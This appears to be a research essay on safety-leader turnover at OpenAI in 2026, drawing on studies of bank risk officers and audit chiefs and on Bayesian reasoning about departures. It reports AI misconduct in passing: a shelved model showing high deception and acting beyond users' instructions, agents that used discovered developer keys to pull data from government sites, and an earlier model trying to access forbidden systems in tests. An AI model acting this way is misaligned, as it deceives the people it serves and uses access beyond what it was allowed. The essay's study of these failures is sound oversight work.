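| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September | Deception and unauthorised behaviour in the model | Jain |

Neither OpenAI's account of the August measures nor press reports on the September decisions identify who ordered them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman defended the first pause by saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. His defence does not show whether he ordered the pause or accepted a recommendation from someone like Jain or Glaese.

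The first pause is also a poor test of the July changes. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) dates it to July, so it may have begun while OpenAI was still rearranging its safety teams. The longer hold is more informative because the company kept it in place after the two weeks were over and released the run only once new requirements were in force. By then OpenAI had also concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) adds that technical staff had told a security conference that same week that the company was slowing testing while it improved security.

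OpenAI called the cost and the delay to its research "great". Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the risk function could still stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press linked the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced, and reported that the model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). So OpenAI gave up a commercial improvement,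 at least for a time, because staff thought its risks were too high.

The model's deception and its exceeding of instructions also bear on the worry about the whole picture, because neither fits neatly under cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or self-improvement. Someone outside those three subjects had to look for these faults and persuade the company that they mattered. That person could have been on an alignment team, which would fit Chen's argument that safety staff should work close to the researchers.

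Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. In tests built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Jain's team may therefore have been comparing the new version with an unusually good predecessor. That would have made it easier to say no, because the decline in safety would have been obvious.

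### Did events force OpenAI's hand?

Someone who thinks the risk function has lost its power can reply that OpenAI had little choice but to pause. The first pause followed a break-in at another company. When OpenAI announced the September pause, it was also reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to gather data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. After such incidents, a safety leader would need little standing to win the argument for a pause.

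Outside pressure was growing too. In August, the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models and restrict their sale, and Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to help examine the break-in, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due at the White House and Altman was due to address the company's developer conference.

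The dates complicate this reply. Condon reported that OpenAI decided on the September pause hours after disclosing the government website cases on 25 September. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later said that the pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. If so, OpenAI stopped training five days before the bad publicity, though it may have known that the publicity was coming. An incident still prompted the pause, but it was one that OpenAI's staff could have treated as minor.

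Political pressure was also mixed. Donald Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had no reason to expect the White House to punish it for carrying on.

The reply is weakest for GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has reported that this model attacked or deceived anyone outside the company. Jain cited faults in the model itself, and *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which would be odd if the company were staging a show of caution. The recent incidents surely made executives more willing to listen, but someone still had to judge this model separately and conclude that it was not good enough.

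Shelving the next model may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by postponing a new model. News reports also disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it, and a safety leader needs less authority to delay a release than to cancel it.

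A harder problem is that Jain may have been asking for something Altman already wanted. By 11 September, after warnings from former researchers, resignations and the security disclosures, Altman had told staff that he was considering a voluntary slowdown with rival labs. A safety leader needs little standing to say no to a chief executive who already wants to slow down. A stronger test would be a launch that Altman, Chen and Glaese all wanted and Jain opposed, when there had been no recent incident. There is no public record of such a case since July.

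OpenAI shelved one model, so its risk function can still stop a launch despite the turnover. It may be able to do so only when senior executives are already worried. David Robinson's complaint about rushed launches is consistent with the decision to shelve the model, since a company can stop its worst release and still rush the others.

The departures may even have given the people who stayed some leverage. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If executives believed that too, they had a reason to listen to Jain that did not depend on the organisation chart. That leverage would be unreliable, though, because it depends on researchers being ready to resign and on executives still minding when they do.

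## What studies and inquiries say about turnover among risk and compliance officers

Labs have had safety leaders for only a few years and publish little about their objections, so nobody can yet measure how launches change after one leaves. Banks have employed chief risk officers since around 2000, and many listed companies have had heads of internal audit for longer, but there is little direct evidence on turnover even there. In *Risk Governance*, a 2023 doctoral thesis, Afaneh found only one earlier study of whether a chief risk officer's tenure affects a bank's risks, and it had combined tenure with five other characteristics in a single index. Researchers know more about heads of internal audit and chief financial officers, because companies have to correct errors in their accounts and researchers can easily count the corrections.

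### How long risk officers stay

The executive search firm Second Line Advisors (2018) found that chief risk officers at the 50 largest US bank holding companies had been in their jobs for an average of 3.54 years, down from 4.1 a year earlier, according to American Banker. The average fell partly because some officers retired and partly because banks wanted officers with new skills, such as a better grasp of technology, and often recruited them from rivals.

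These averages measure how long current officers had served so far, which equals the average completed term if officers are equally likely to leave in any month. The earlier calculation of how quickly a lab loses people who were present at a decision uses the same assumption. Under it, about a quarter of the 50 officers would have been in their first year. The actual share was 38% at banks with more than $250 billion in assets and 27% at the others. Those percentages are consistent with 5 of 13 officers and 10 of 37, so a couple more or fewer appointments would have changed them a lot.

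Afaneh's data for 2016 to 2019 show slightly longer tenures, averaging 4.46 years at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and 5.05 years at smaller ones. The most recent counts are for a related post, the general counsel, or chief lawyer. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Short tenure of external hires driving turnover among Fortune 500 general counsel* reports that 65 Fortune 500 companies appointed one in 2025, down from 70 in 2024. The firm's older *Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times* covers chief compliance officers, who make sure that a company obeys the law. It reports that in 2015, 35% of companies had hired a new one in the previous three years.

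The last column of the table converts each count into an approximate term, again assuming that people leave at a constant rate.

| Post | Count | Approximate term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief risk officer, 50 largest US bank holding companies | 3.54 years served so far, 2018 | 3.5 years |
| Chief risk officer, US banks with at least $10 billion in assets | 4.46 years served so far, 2016–19 | 4.5 years |
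| Chief compliance officer | 35% of companies hired one within three years, 2015 | 7 years |
| General counsel, Fortune 500 | 65 appointments in 2025 | 7 to 8 years |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Three heads between October 2023 and July 2026 | 7.5 months |

OpenAI's heads of preparedness lasted less than a fifth as long as the chief risk officers of the biggest banks. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chief risk officer is a top executive and the head of preparedness probably reported to the head of safety systems. Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems for 20 months to two years, about half as long as the banks' chief risk officers lasted.

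Ordinary risk staff can be much more stable than their leaders. Central Banking's *Exit rate of risk management staff averages over 10%* reports that 25 central banks lost an average of about 14% of their risk staff over three years, although one bank lost 80% and six lost nobody. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had lost 47% of its AGI safety staff, more than three times that average. But few employers are as stable as a central bank, and people with AGI safety skills had much better offers elsewhere.

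Many of these departures have ordinary explanations. When companies dismiss a general counsel, they most often cite a merger, a restructuring, a bankruptcy or the end of the position, according to Audit Analytics' *General Counsel and Chief Legal Officer Departures*.

### After a head of internal audit leaves

Heads of internal audit, like safety leaders, check other people's work and don't bring in revenue. In *Do Chief Audit Executives Matter?* (2021), Lobo, Lyu and colleagues studied small and medium-sized companies listed in China. When the head of internal audit changed, the quality of financial reporting and internal controls fell, and it fell further if the successor knew less about finance than the predecessor. The association was also stronger when the head had left for personal reasons than when the company had moved them to another job. This may be partly because someone who stays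 at the company can still answer questions.

Bills, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Chief Audit Executive Turnover in Taiwan*, found that companies were more likely to misstate their accounts after a change of chief audit executive, though this mostly lasted for one period. Their returns and market value were also lower for two to five years. Share prices tended to fall around the announcement, whatever reason the company gave.

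Trouble at the companies may have caused the turnover in these studies. An audit chief who sees the controls failing may leave before anyone else notices, and a board may replace one who missed a problem. Wells Fargo hired an outsider as chief risk officer in 2018, after a scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. A comparison of banks that year would have shown a new risk chief at a troubled bank, even though the trouble began before the hire.

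Lobo and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching companies that had changed their audit chief with similar ones that had not. They also ran placebo tests, which check whether the same effect appears where no change took place. These methods account fairly well for differences that researchers can measure, but they can't do much about cases where an audit chief resigns over a problem that has not yet appeared in any data.

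The two effects Bills and colleagues found may well have different causes. A new audit chief could plausibly miss errors for a year while learning the job. Losing an audit chief seems much less likely to depress profits for five years, so the lower profits probably arose because the companies were already in difficulty.

### Deaths and compulsory retirements

McVay and Rabier, in *How Resilient Are Firms' Financial Reporting Processes*, studied companies whose chief financial officers died suddenly, because such deaths have nothing to do with the company's accounts. In the year after the death, the chance that a company would file its accounts late or later have to correct them doubled on average. The effect was larger at complex companies and smaller at those with strong internal controls. The Foster School of Business's *Financial Fallout* attributes the difference to institutional knowledge,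 which a replacement can pick up more easily if the company has detailed procedures, qualified staff and a succession plan.

Sudden deaths of chief financial officers provide the best evidence that losing one person can cause errors, but the harm is probably greater than in an ordinary change because a sudden death allows no handover and colleagues are grieving. Aleksander Mądry, by contrast, stayed at OpenAI after he stopped running Preparedness. A chief financial officer produces the accounts, while a risk officer mainly checks what others produce, so the damage from losing a risk officer may take longer to appear.

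Losing a compliance officer can expose weaknesses that were already there, as one enforcement case shows. The founder of an investment adviser, who was also its chief compliance officer, died in 2019, around the time of an examination by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Cites Adviser Whose Founder and CCO Had Died* (2025), the SEC alleged that the firm had not planned for such a loss and lacked properly designed policies. The firm brought in an outside compliance officer, but the SEC alleged that it had still not fixed many of the problems when examiners returned in 2021.

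Losing a leader sometimes helps a company. Jenter's *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) examines 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. According to the abstract, most sudden deaths caused large losses of shareholder value, especially when the chief executive was young or new to the job. The sudden deaths of old and long-serving chief executives led on average to large gains, which suggests that boards had kept some of them too long.

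If the same is true of safety leaders, a lab loses more when one leaves after eight months than after ten years. All three of OpenAI's heads of preparedness left the post early. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and investors might welcome the departure of a safety leader who was good at delaying launches.

Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri isolated the effect of a new chief by studying state-owned banks in India, whose chiefs must retire at a fixed age however well the bank is doing. Reported bad loans rose after a new chief arrived, probably because newcomers had less reason than their predecessors to hide old bad loans, not because they had made worse ones within months. A new safety leader may likewise report more problems than the last one did, and a lab that judged leaders by that number would wrongly conclude that the new leader was worse.

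### Do risk officers reduce risk?

Turnover among risk officers hardly matters if they don't affect what a company does, and research on banks is divided on whether they do.

The best-known evidence in favour of chief risk officers is a 2013 study by Ellul and Yerramilli. They scored US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also covered the board's risk committee. According to Afaneh's summary, banks with higher scores in 2006 had fewer bad loans during the financial crisis that followed.

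Cautious banks may simply choose powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using changes at comparable banks to predict each bank's score, but that works only if those changes affected the bank's risk solely through its score.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made something closer to an experiment possible by requiring banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer, and listed banks with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee of the board. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and how far it fell on the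 worst 5% of days.

Neither the committee nor the risk officer reduced risk. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but these two requirements do not seem to have been the reason.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues thought their result was compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they had measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whereas the earlier study measured how strong the officer was. They could not tell from public documents whether an officer really reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required. The banks in the experiment had also not appointed a chief risk officer until they had to, and they may have been the least inclined to listen to one.

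Pernell, Jung and Dobbin concluded in 2017 that banks that hired chief risk officers between 1995 and 2010 took on more risk through derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take chances afterwards. Executives at a lab could react the same way, approving a launch that would have worried them before they hired a respected head of preparedness.

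*To control or to compromise?* reports that companies whose compliance chiefs held more senior positions were more likely to violate the US law against bribing foreign officials. The study treats the promotion as a compromise that allows more aggressive policies. But a company that already expects trouble over bribery has an obvious reason to promote its compliance chief.

Afaneh's thesis, one of the few works to test tenure directly, covers 241 US banks over four years. Banks whose chief risk officers had served longer had fewer bad loans and more capital, but their overall risk of insolvency was no different.

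The result for bad loans is fragile. Afaneh reports it from two of four statistical models, but not from the one that compares each bank with itself over time. The raw averages are also almost identical, with bad loans making up 0.583% of all loans where the risk officer had served more than three years and 0.585% where they had served less. A well-run bank might keep both its borrowers and its risk officer for the same reasons, without either affecting the other.

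Together, these studies suggest that companies gain little from just filling the post. They don't show whether losing a risk officer with real influence does harm, because an officer who disappears from the data may or may not have had any. The effect of OpenAI's 2025–26 vacancy is also hard to judge, because the Safety Advisory Group was still governing the work.

### Turnover among the staff

A risk officer depends on the people who do the checking. *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* uses the résumés of more than 65,000 auditors at US accounting firms. Offices with higher turnover were more likely to miss serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and those clients were more likely to have to correct their annual reports.

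The study also used auditors' job opportunities elsewhere to separate cause from effect. A good local job market draws people away even from a well-run office, so turnover that follows the market is less likely to be a result of bad audits. The harm came mostly from losing auditors with four to eight years' experience, who know enough to recognize a wrong answer and still examine the evidence themselves. A comparable loss at an AI lab might be David Robinson's departure from OpenAI after three and a half years.

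Turnover among the people who take risks may matter as much as turnover among those who check them. Vladimir Mukharlyamov studied the careers of more than 250,000 employees at 224 banks before and during the 2008 crisis. According to Klement's summary, share prices fell 13.2% more in 2008 at banks with 8% higher employee turnover. Klement thinks this is because people who expect to be gone when a risk goes wrong have less reason to avoid it.

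Mukharlyamov studied bank employees in general, including lending and trading staff, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when a bank loses its risk staff. Banks that take more risk may also attract people who change jobs often. Still, the study suggests that a lab could weaken its safety by frequently replacing the researchers who train its models, even if every safety leader stayed.

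Across all kinds of organisation, the average link between turnover and performance is weak. Park and Shaw's 2013 meta-analysis, which pooled many earlier studies, found a correlation of −0.15, meaning that turnover accounts for only about 2% of the differences in performance. Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Hancock and colleagues, found −0.03, or about 0.1% of the differences. Such averages mix shops and call centres with hospitals, so they can hide a large effect in a few important jobs, but they are still a good reason to doubt that turnover must be ruinous.

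Harm is easier to count in nursing homes than in most businesses. Nicholas Castle compared 420 American homes in a 2001 study and found that those that changed administrators more often tended to give worse care, including more pressure ulcers. Even so, it is uncertain whether the turnover caused the worse care. Few administrators want to stay in a home that is short of money and staff, and its residents would get poor care whoever was in charge.

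### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk chief

Official inquiries can examine a single failure in more detail than a statistical study can, but investigators know the outcome and may give too much weight to whatever looks bad in hindsight.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day. It had been without a chief risk officer for about eight months, from April 2022 until around the new year. Banking Dive quotes James Lam, a risk consultant, as saying the bank had lacked a strong, independent chief risk officer.

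The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure had four main findings: the bank's directors and managers failed to manage their risks, supervisors did not understand how serious the problems were, supervisors did not make the bank fix the problems they did find, and looser rules made supervision harder. None of these findings was about turnover, though the vacancy was part of the background to the first.

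The bank bought most of its long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer. Its exposure to interest rates had exceeded the bank's limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month the chief risk officer gave up the role, managers dealt with one such breach by changing their model's assumptions so that the risk looked smaller.

A good risk officer might have challenged that change and persuaded the bank to sell bonds or hedge against rising rates over the summer, but the post was vacant. The bank already had a long record of ignoring its own limits, though, and when it failed it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as its peers.

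### Credit Suisse before Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, a private investment firm, could not pay for huge bets on a few shares. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the report that July.

The investigators blamed turnover more than the Federal Reserve had. Departures and cost-cutting had left less experienced people in important risk jobs. Someone from sales who had handled the Archegos account took a senior job on the risk team inside the business that served hedge funds. This made the team a weaker check on the business, even though the post was filled.

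According to the report, the main fault lay with managers who chased short-term profit and did not act on warnings. Archegos had repeatedly broken its risk limits. The bank's committee for risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in early March 2021, less than three weeks before the default, but the bank never made Archegos post enough collateral.

Another client, Malachite Capital, had defaulted a year earlier and cost Credit Suisse more than $200 million. The bank therefore had the information and a recent warning, but it was short of people with both the experience to see how urgent the problem was and the standing to insist on action. Klement reports that Credit Suisse had the second-highest voluntary turnover of any European bank over the five years before its collapse in 2023, though the rate rose most sharply after the pandemic, when much of the damage from Archegos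 was already done.

### The managers of Texas City

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an outdated vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board published its investigation two years later.

The refinery had changed leaders often since BP took it over in its merger with Amoco. The board found that BP had not properly assessed how changes in people, policies and organisation could affect process safety. A manager who expects to move on within two or three years also has an incentive to postpone repairs, because the savings appear at once and a successor has to deal with the breakdowns.

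However, the board put much more emphasis on cost-cutting and weak oversight. BP had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by a quarter after the merger, and managers had passed up chances to replace the old vent system. BP's directors paid too little attention to the danger of a major accident. Executives were reassured by a falling rate of ordinary injuries, such as slips and cuts, but that rate is almost no help in predicting a refinery explosion.

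The leaders of the Texas City refinery knew it was dangerous but had neither the time nor the budget to repair years of neglect, so forgetting was not the main problem there either. In late 2004 the refinery's manager asked a consultancy, Telos, to survey the workforce. More than 1,000 people took part, and many feared that someone would be killed at the site. Telos reported in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

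### Applying this to AI labs

Lobo and colleagues' finding about successors should apply to labs, because it depends on expertise and access to the predecessor, which matter in any technical job. It counts in favour of OpenAI's choice of an insider, Saachi Jain, to run safety systems, and suggests that Mądry's reassignment did less damage than a resignation would have.

The temporary harm that Bills and colleagues found could be worse at a lab, because a company issues one set of annual accounts in the year after an audit chief leaves, while a lab may launch many models. As an invented example, suppose a safety team normally misses a serious fault in 2% of launches, and a change of leader doubles this to 4% for a year, as the deaths of finance chiefs doubled the chance of a reporting failure. Over ten launches, the chance of at least one miss rises from 18% to 34%. A weakness that seems brief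 by a bank's standards could therefore affect a whole generation of models.

A lab may not get a year to recover, either. If people leave at random and each change weakens the risk function for 12 months, a bank whose risk officers stay 42.5 months on average has a weakened risk function about 25% of the time. For OpenAI's Preparedness post, where the average stay is seven and a half months, the figure is about 80%. A new head of preparedness might learn the job much faster than an audit chief, especially if the tests are new to everybody. If each change weakened the function for three months instead, OpenAI's figure would be about 33%.

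The studies of bank risk officers support the earlier argument about standing. A title alone gives a lab little protection, so whether the post is filled or vacant is weak evidence of how safe the lab is. It would matter more if a lab replaced a leader whom executives obeyed with one they could ignore, as Credit Suisse seems to have done on a smaller scale.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI labs, because nobody knows how the chance of missing a dangerous capability compares with the chance of filing accounts late. Companies correct their accounts often enough for researchers to count the corrections, whereas a lab's risk function could get worse for years without a catastrophe. Companies can also fix an accounting error long after making it, but a lab can't undo an attack that someone has carried out with its model.

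When a bank's risk officer leaves, outside auditors and government supervisors still remember some of the bank's past problems. AI labs have fewer such people, so turnover is more dangerous for them. But AI technology also changes faster than banking, which strengthens the case for bringing in newcomers.

The Chemical Safety Board's criticism of BP applies unusually well to the labs because it covered reorganisations as well as departures. Mark Chen's memo on OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation described the benefits he expected. An assessment that addressed the board's criticism would also have to list the checks done under the old structure, identify who would do each one afterwards, and test whether they could.

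## What outsiders can infer from a departure

Without access to a lab's staff, outsiders can't list the checks it did before a reorganisation and test whether anyone still does them. They can see a departure much more easily, and it can lower their trust in the lab's safety promises for two separate reasons. It may be a sign that something is wrong inside the lab, and it removes a person they were relying on.

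### Promises that depend on people

In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its new corporate structure. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreements centered on a promise to put decisions about safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Outsiders can hardly check this. If OpenAI releases a model after a week of argument, they see the release but not whether expected revenue was the deciding factor. Zico Kolter's committee can see more, so anyone who trusts the promise is mostly trusting Kolter, the other members and the staff who brief them.

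Suppose a legislator knows David Robinson and believes he would never put his name to a misleading launch report. When Robinson resigns, the legislator loses that assurance, even if OpenAI is exactly as careful as before, and has only a general opinion of the people OpenAI appoints to rely on. An unknown successor has to earn the trust that someone with a strong reputation can restore quickly.

It is harder to judge what a departure reveals about the lab, because people leave for many reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps with this.

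### An example with Bayes' rule

In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, management is weakening the risk function at 20, and the other 80 are sound. An outsider who can't tell them apart should start by assuming a 20% chance that any given lab is one of the 20.

Suppose that 20 of 100 labs have a risk function that is being weakened and the other 80 are sound. In one year, 15% of the weakened labs and 5% of the sound ones lose a safety leader through a protest resignation, which makes three weakened labs and four sound ones. If an outsider sees such a resignation at a lab, the chance that the lab is being weakened rises from 20% to 3/7, or 43%. The chance has more than doubled, but the lab is still more likely to be sound.

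Quiet exits are more common than public ones at all labs. Suppose that, out of 100 labs, 20 have a weakened risk function and 80 have a sound one. If 40% of the weakened labs and 30% of the sound ones have a quiet exit, that makes eight weakened labs and 24 sound ones. The chance that a lab with a quiet exit is weakened is then 8/32, or 25%.

Odds make it easier to combine several exits. A 20% chance that a lab is weakened equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each exit, the outsider multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that exit is at a weakened lab than at a sound one. The ratio for a quiet exit is 4/3, so three quiet exits with separate causes raise the odds to 0.25 × (4/3)³ ≈ 0.59, or a 37% chance that the lab is weakened.

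The calculation changes if one reorganisation caused all three exits. The first exit still raises the chance of a weakened lab to 25%. But once the reorganisation has begun, the other two would probably leave almost any lab. If each has a 90% chance of leaving a weakened lab and an 88% chance of leaving a sound one, their exits together raise the chance of a weakened lab only from 25% to 26%.

| What outsiders see | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the risk function is being weakened |
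| --- | --- | --- |
| No news | 1 | 20% |
| One protest resignation | 3 | 43% |
| One quiet exit | 1.33 | 25% |
| Three quiet exits with separate causes | 2.37 | 37% |
| Three quiet exits caused by one reorganisation | 1.39 | 26% |

Johannes Heidecke's exit from OpenAI and the end of Dylan Scandinaro's time as head of preparedness both came during the reorganisation of July 2026. It makes more sense to count the reorganisation once and ask what it changed than to treat each departure as separate evidence. Readers can easily do the latter when press timelines list the departures by name. Gizmodo also emphasised the repeated turnover, comparing leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers.

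The departures of 2024 are less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated them. But he told Goldman that he was worried before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". If the same event persuaded several of his colleagues to leave, their decisions were not independent, even if nobody coordinated them, and the ten names on Goldman's list are much weaker evidence than ten independent departures would be.

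People who agree on how revealing a resignation is can still disagree about the lab. After the same protest resignation, someone who had put the chance of a problem at the lab at 5% should raise it to 14%, and someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to 75%.

A departure should change an outsider's trust in a particular promise less than it changes their estimate of whether the lab is sound. Suppose a sound lab keeps a promise 90% of the time and a weakened one 50%. Before any news of a departure, the outsider should put the chance that the lab keeps the promise at 82%. That falls to 80% after a quiet exit and 73% after a protest resignation, so one departure should rarely make someone stop trusting a lab.

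### When silence meant nothing

The quiet exit in the example is mild news because the leaver could have complained and chose not to. For years, many people who left OpenAI didn't have that choice. From at least 2019, the company asked departing employees to sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The latter forbid criticism of the company, even criticism based on facts that are already public. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was often most of their total pay.

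If everyone at the imaginary labs signs, the three protest resignations at weakened labs and the four at sound labs look like quiet exits, so there appear to be 11 quiet exits at weakened labs and 28 at sound ones. Every exit then implies a 28% chance that the lab is weakened, and outsiders can no longer tell the 43% cases from the 25% cases. William Saunders's "no comment" in 2024 could have come from either group.

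Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with Kelsey Piper of Vox, who made the terms public just after Jan Leike left in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Within a week OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the clause also bound OpenAI. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not.

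Outsiders can therefore infer more from an exit from OpenAI without complaint in 2026 than from one in early 2024. Former staff still have to protect confidential information, though, and may not know how much they can safely publish. Commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Joshua Achiam said he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled, 凤凰网 reported. While that is unknown, a vague farewell letter may reflect legal caution as much as a lack of specific complaints.

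### Which signals deserve most weight

The table ranks the signals outsiders can observe around a departure, strongest first. The order is a judgement, and a clear case of a lower-ranked signal can outweigh a doubtful case of a higher-ranked one.

| Signal | Strong evidence of weakening | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed commitment | The lab named an amount or a date and missed it without explanation | The promise was vague, or the lab explained why it had changed course |
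| Change of mandate | The successor can no longer delay launches or see certain tests | Another named person receives the same powers |
| Forfeited pay | The leaver gives up money they could have kept by staying silent | The leaver had already sold most of their shares |
| Stated reasons | The leaver describes a decision that others can check | The leaver expresses general unease |
| Successor and vacancy | The post stays empty much longer than a normal search takes | An experienced successor takes over promptly |
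| Destination | The leaver takes worse-paid work on the same danger | The leaver joins a rival for more money |

Outsiders can start with missed commitments, which they can assess without guessing why someone left. OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power was unusually easy to check in principle, but it still took reporters with inside sources to find out that the team had not received it.

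A promise about access is easier to check because the people promised access can describe what they received. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. The pilot programme appeared to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot could expand, so the promise is not yet broken, but there will be stronger evidence that it was if the limits remain after the pilot ends.

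A change of mandate would be nearly as strong evidence if outsiders could see it clearly, since management decides what the holder of a post may do. But outsiders usually see only a new organisation chart. For example, when OpenAI divided its preparedness work by subject, it removed a layer of management, but each subject lead may have more authority within that subject than before.

Someone who criticises a lab without risking any money might be exaggerating, but few people would risk most of their savings for a complaint they didn't believe. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was therefore strong evidence of his sincerity. OpenAI's later assurance that it would not take the equity doesn't weaken that evidence much, because its strength depends on what he expected to lose when he refused. He could still have been sincere and wrong about the company.

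Some of Leike's stated reasons for leaving could be checked. His broad charge, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That is hard to test by itself, but he also complained that his team was short of computing power, which other people at OpenAI could confirm or deny. One of Robinson's claims can be checked too. In his essay, as Bot Mutiny reported, he wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without accidents. OpenAI could have responded by naming such a colleague, but its spokesperson instead described the company's safety improvements. Still, Robinson may not have met everyone with that experience.

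A vacancy becomes more informative the longer it lasts. Suppose sound labs take four months on average to fill a safety post and weakened labs take eight, and each lab's chance of filling it stays constant from month to month. A vacancy lasting at least t months is e^(t/8) times as likely at a weakened lab as at a sound one. That ratio is 1.3 after two months and 3.5 after ten, so a ten-month vacancy is slightly stronger evidence of weakening than the protest resignation in the example. OpenAI's Preparedness post was vacant for at least that long. But the calculation assumes that the lab is searching throughout, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI was. If other teams had taken over the work, whether they had the same powers matters more than how long the post was empty.

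Where a departing safety leader goes next is usually weak evidence about the lab they left, because a good job attracts people from sound labs too. Leike's move to Anthropic is consistent with his complaint about OpenAI, but an ambitious researcher with a good offer might have made the same move.

If departures are evidence about a lab, arrivals are too. Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI in February 2026, when OpenAI's record of turnover was already well known. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who had since worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano presumably thought the committee could still influence the company. But someone might also join because a lab is doing badly and they hope to help, so an arrival is weaker evidence of a sound lab than it first appears.

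### Directors who leave before bad news

Company boards provide thousands of comparable cases. An independent director sits on a board without working for the company and, like a safety leader, may learn about trouble before the public does. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz followed independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010, during which 7,154 directorships ended (*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, 2015; published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, 2017).

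Most of these departures were routine, because directors tend to retire at around 70. To find the others, Fahlenbrach and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each director's chance of staying from age, other jobs, meeting attendance and similar facts. They called a departure a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises. A second version of the model also included the company's recent performance, to avoid counting directors who had probably lost their seats because of poor results.

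The researchers then looked for four kinds of bad event in the following year: a correction of the accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, a takeover that investors disliked, and an extreme monthly fall in the share price. In an average year, 18.8% of companies had at least one. After a surprise departure, the chance was 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Expected departures didn't predict an increase, and neither did all departures taken together.

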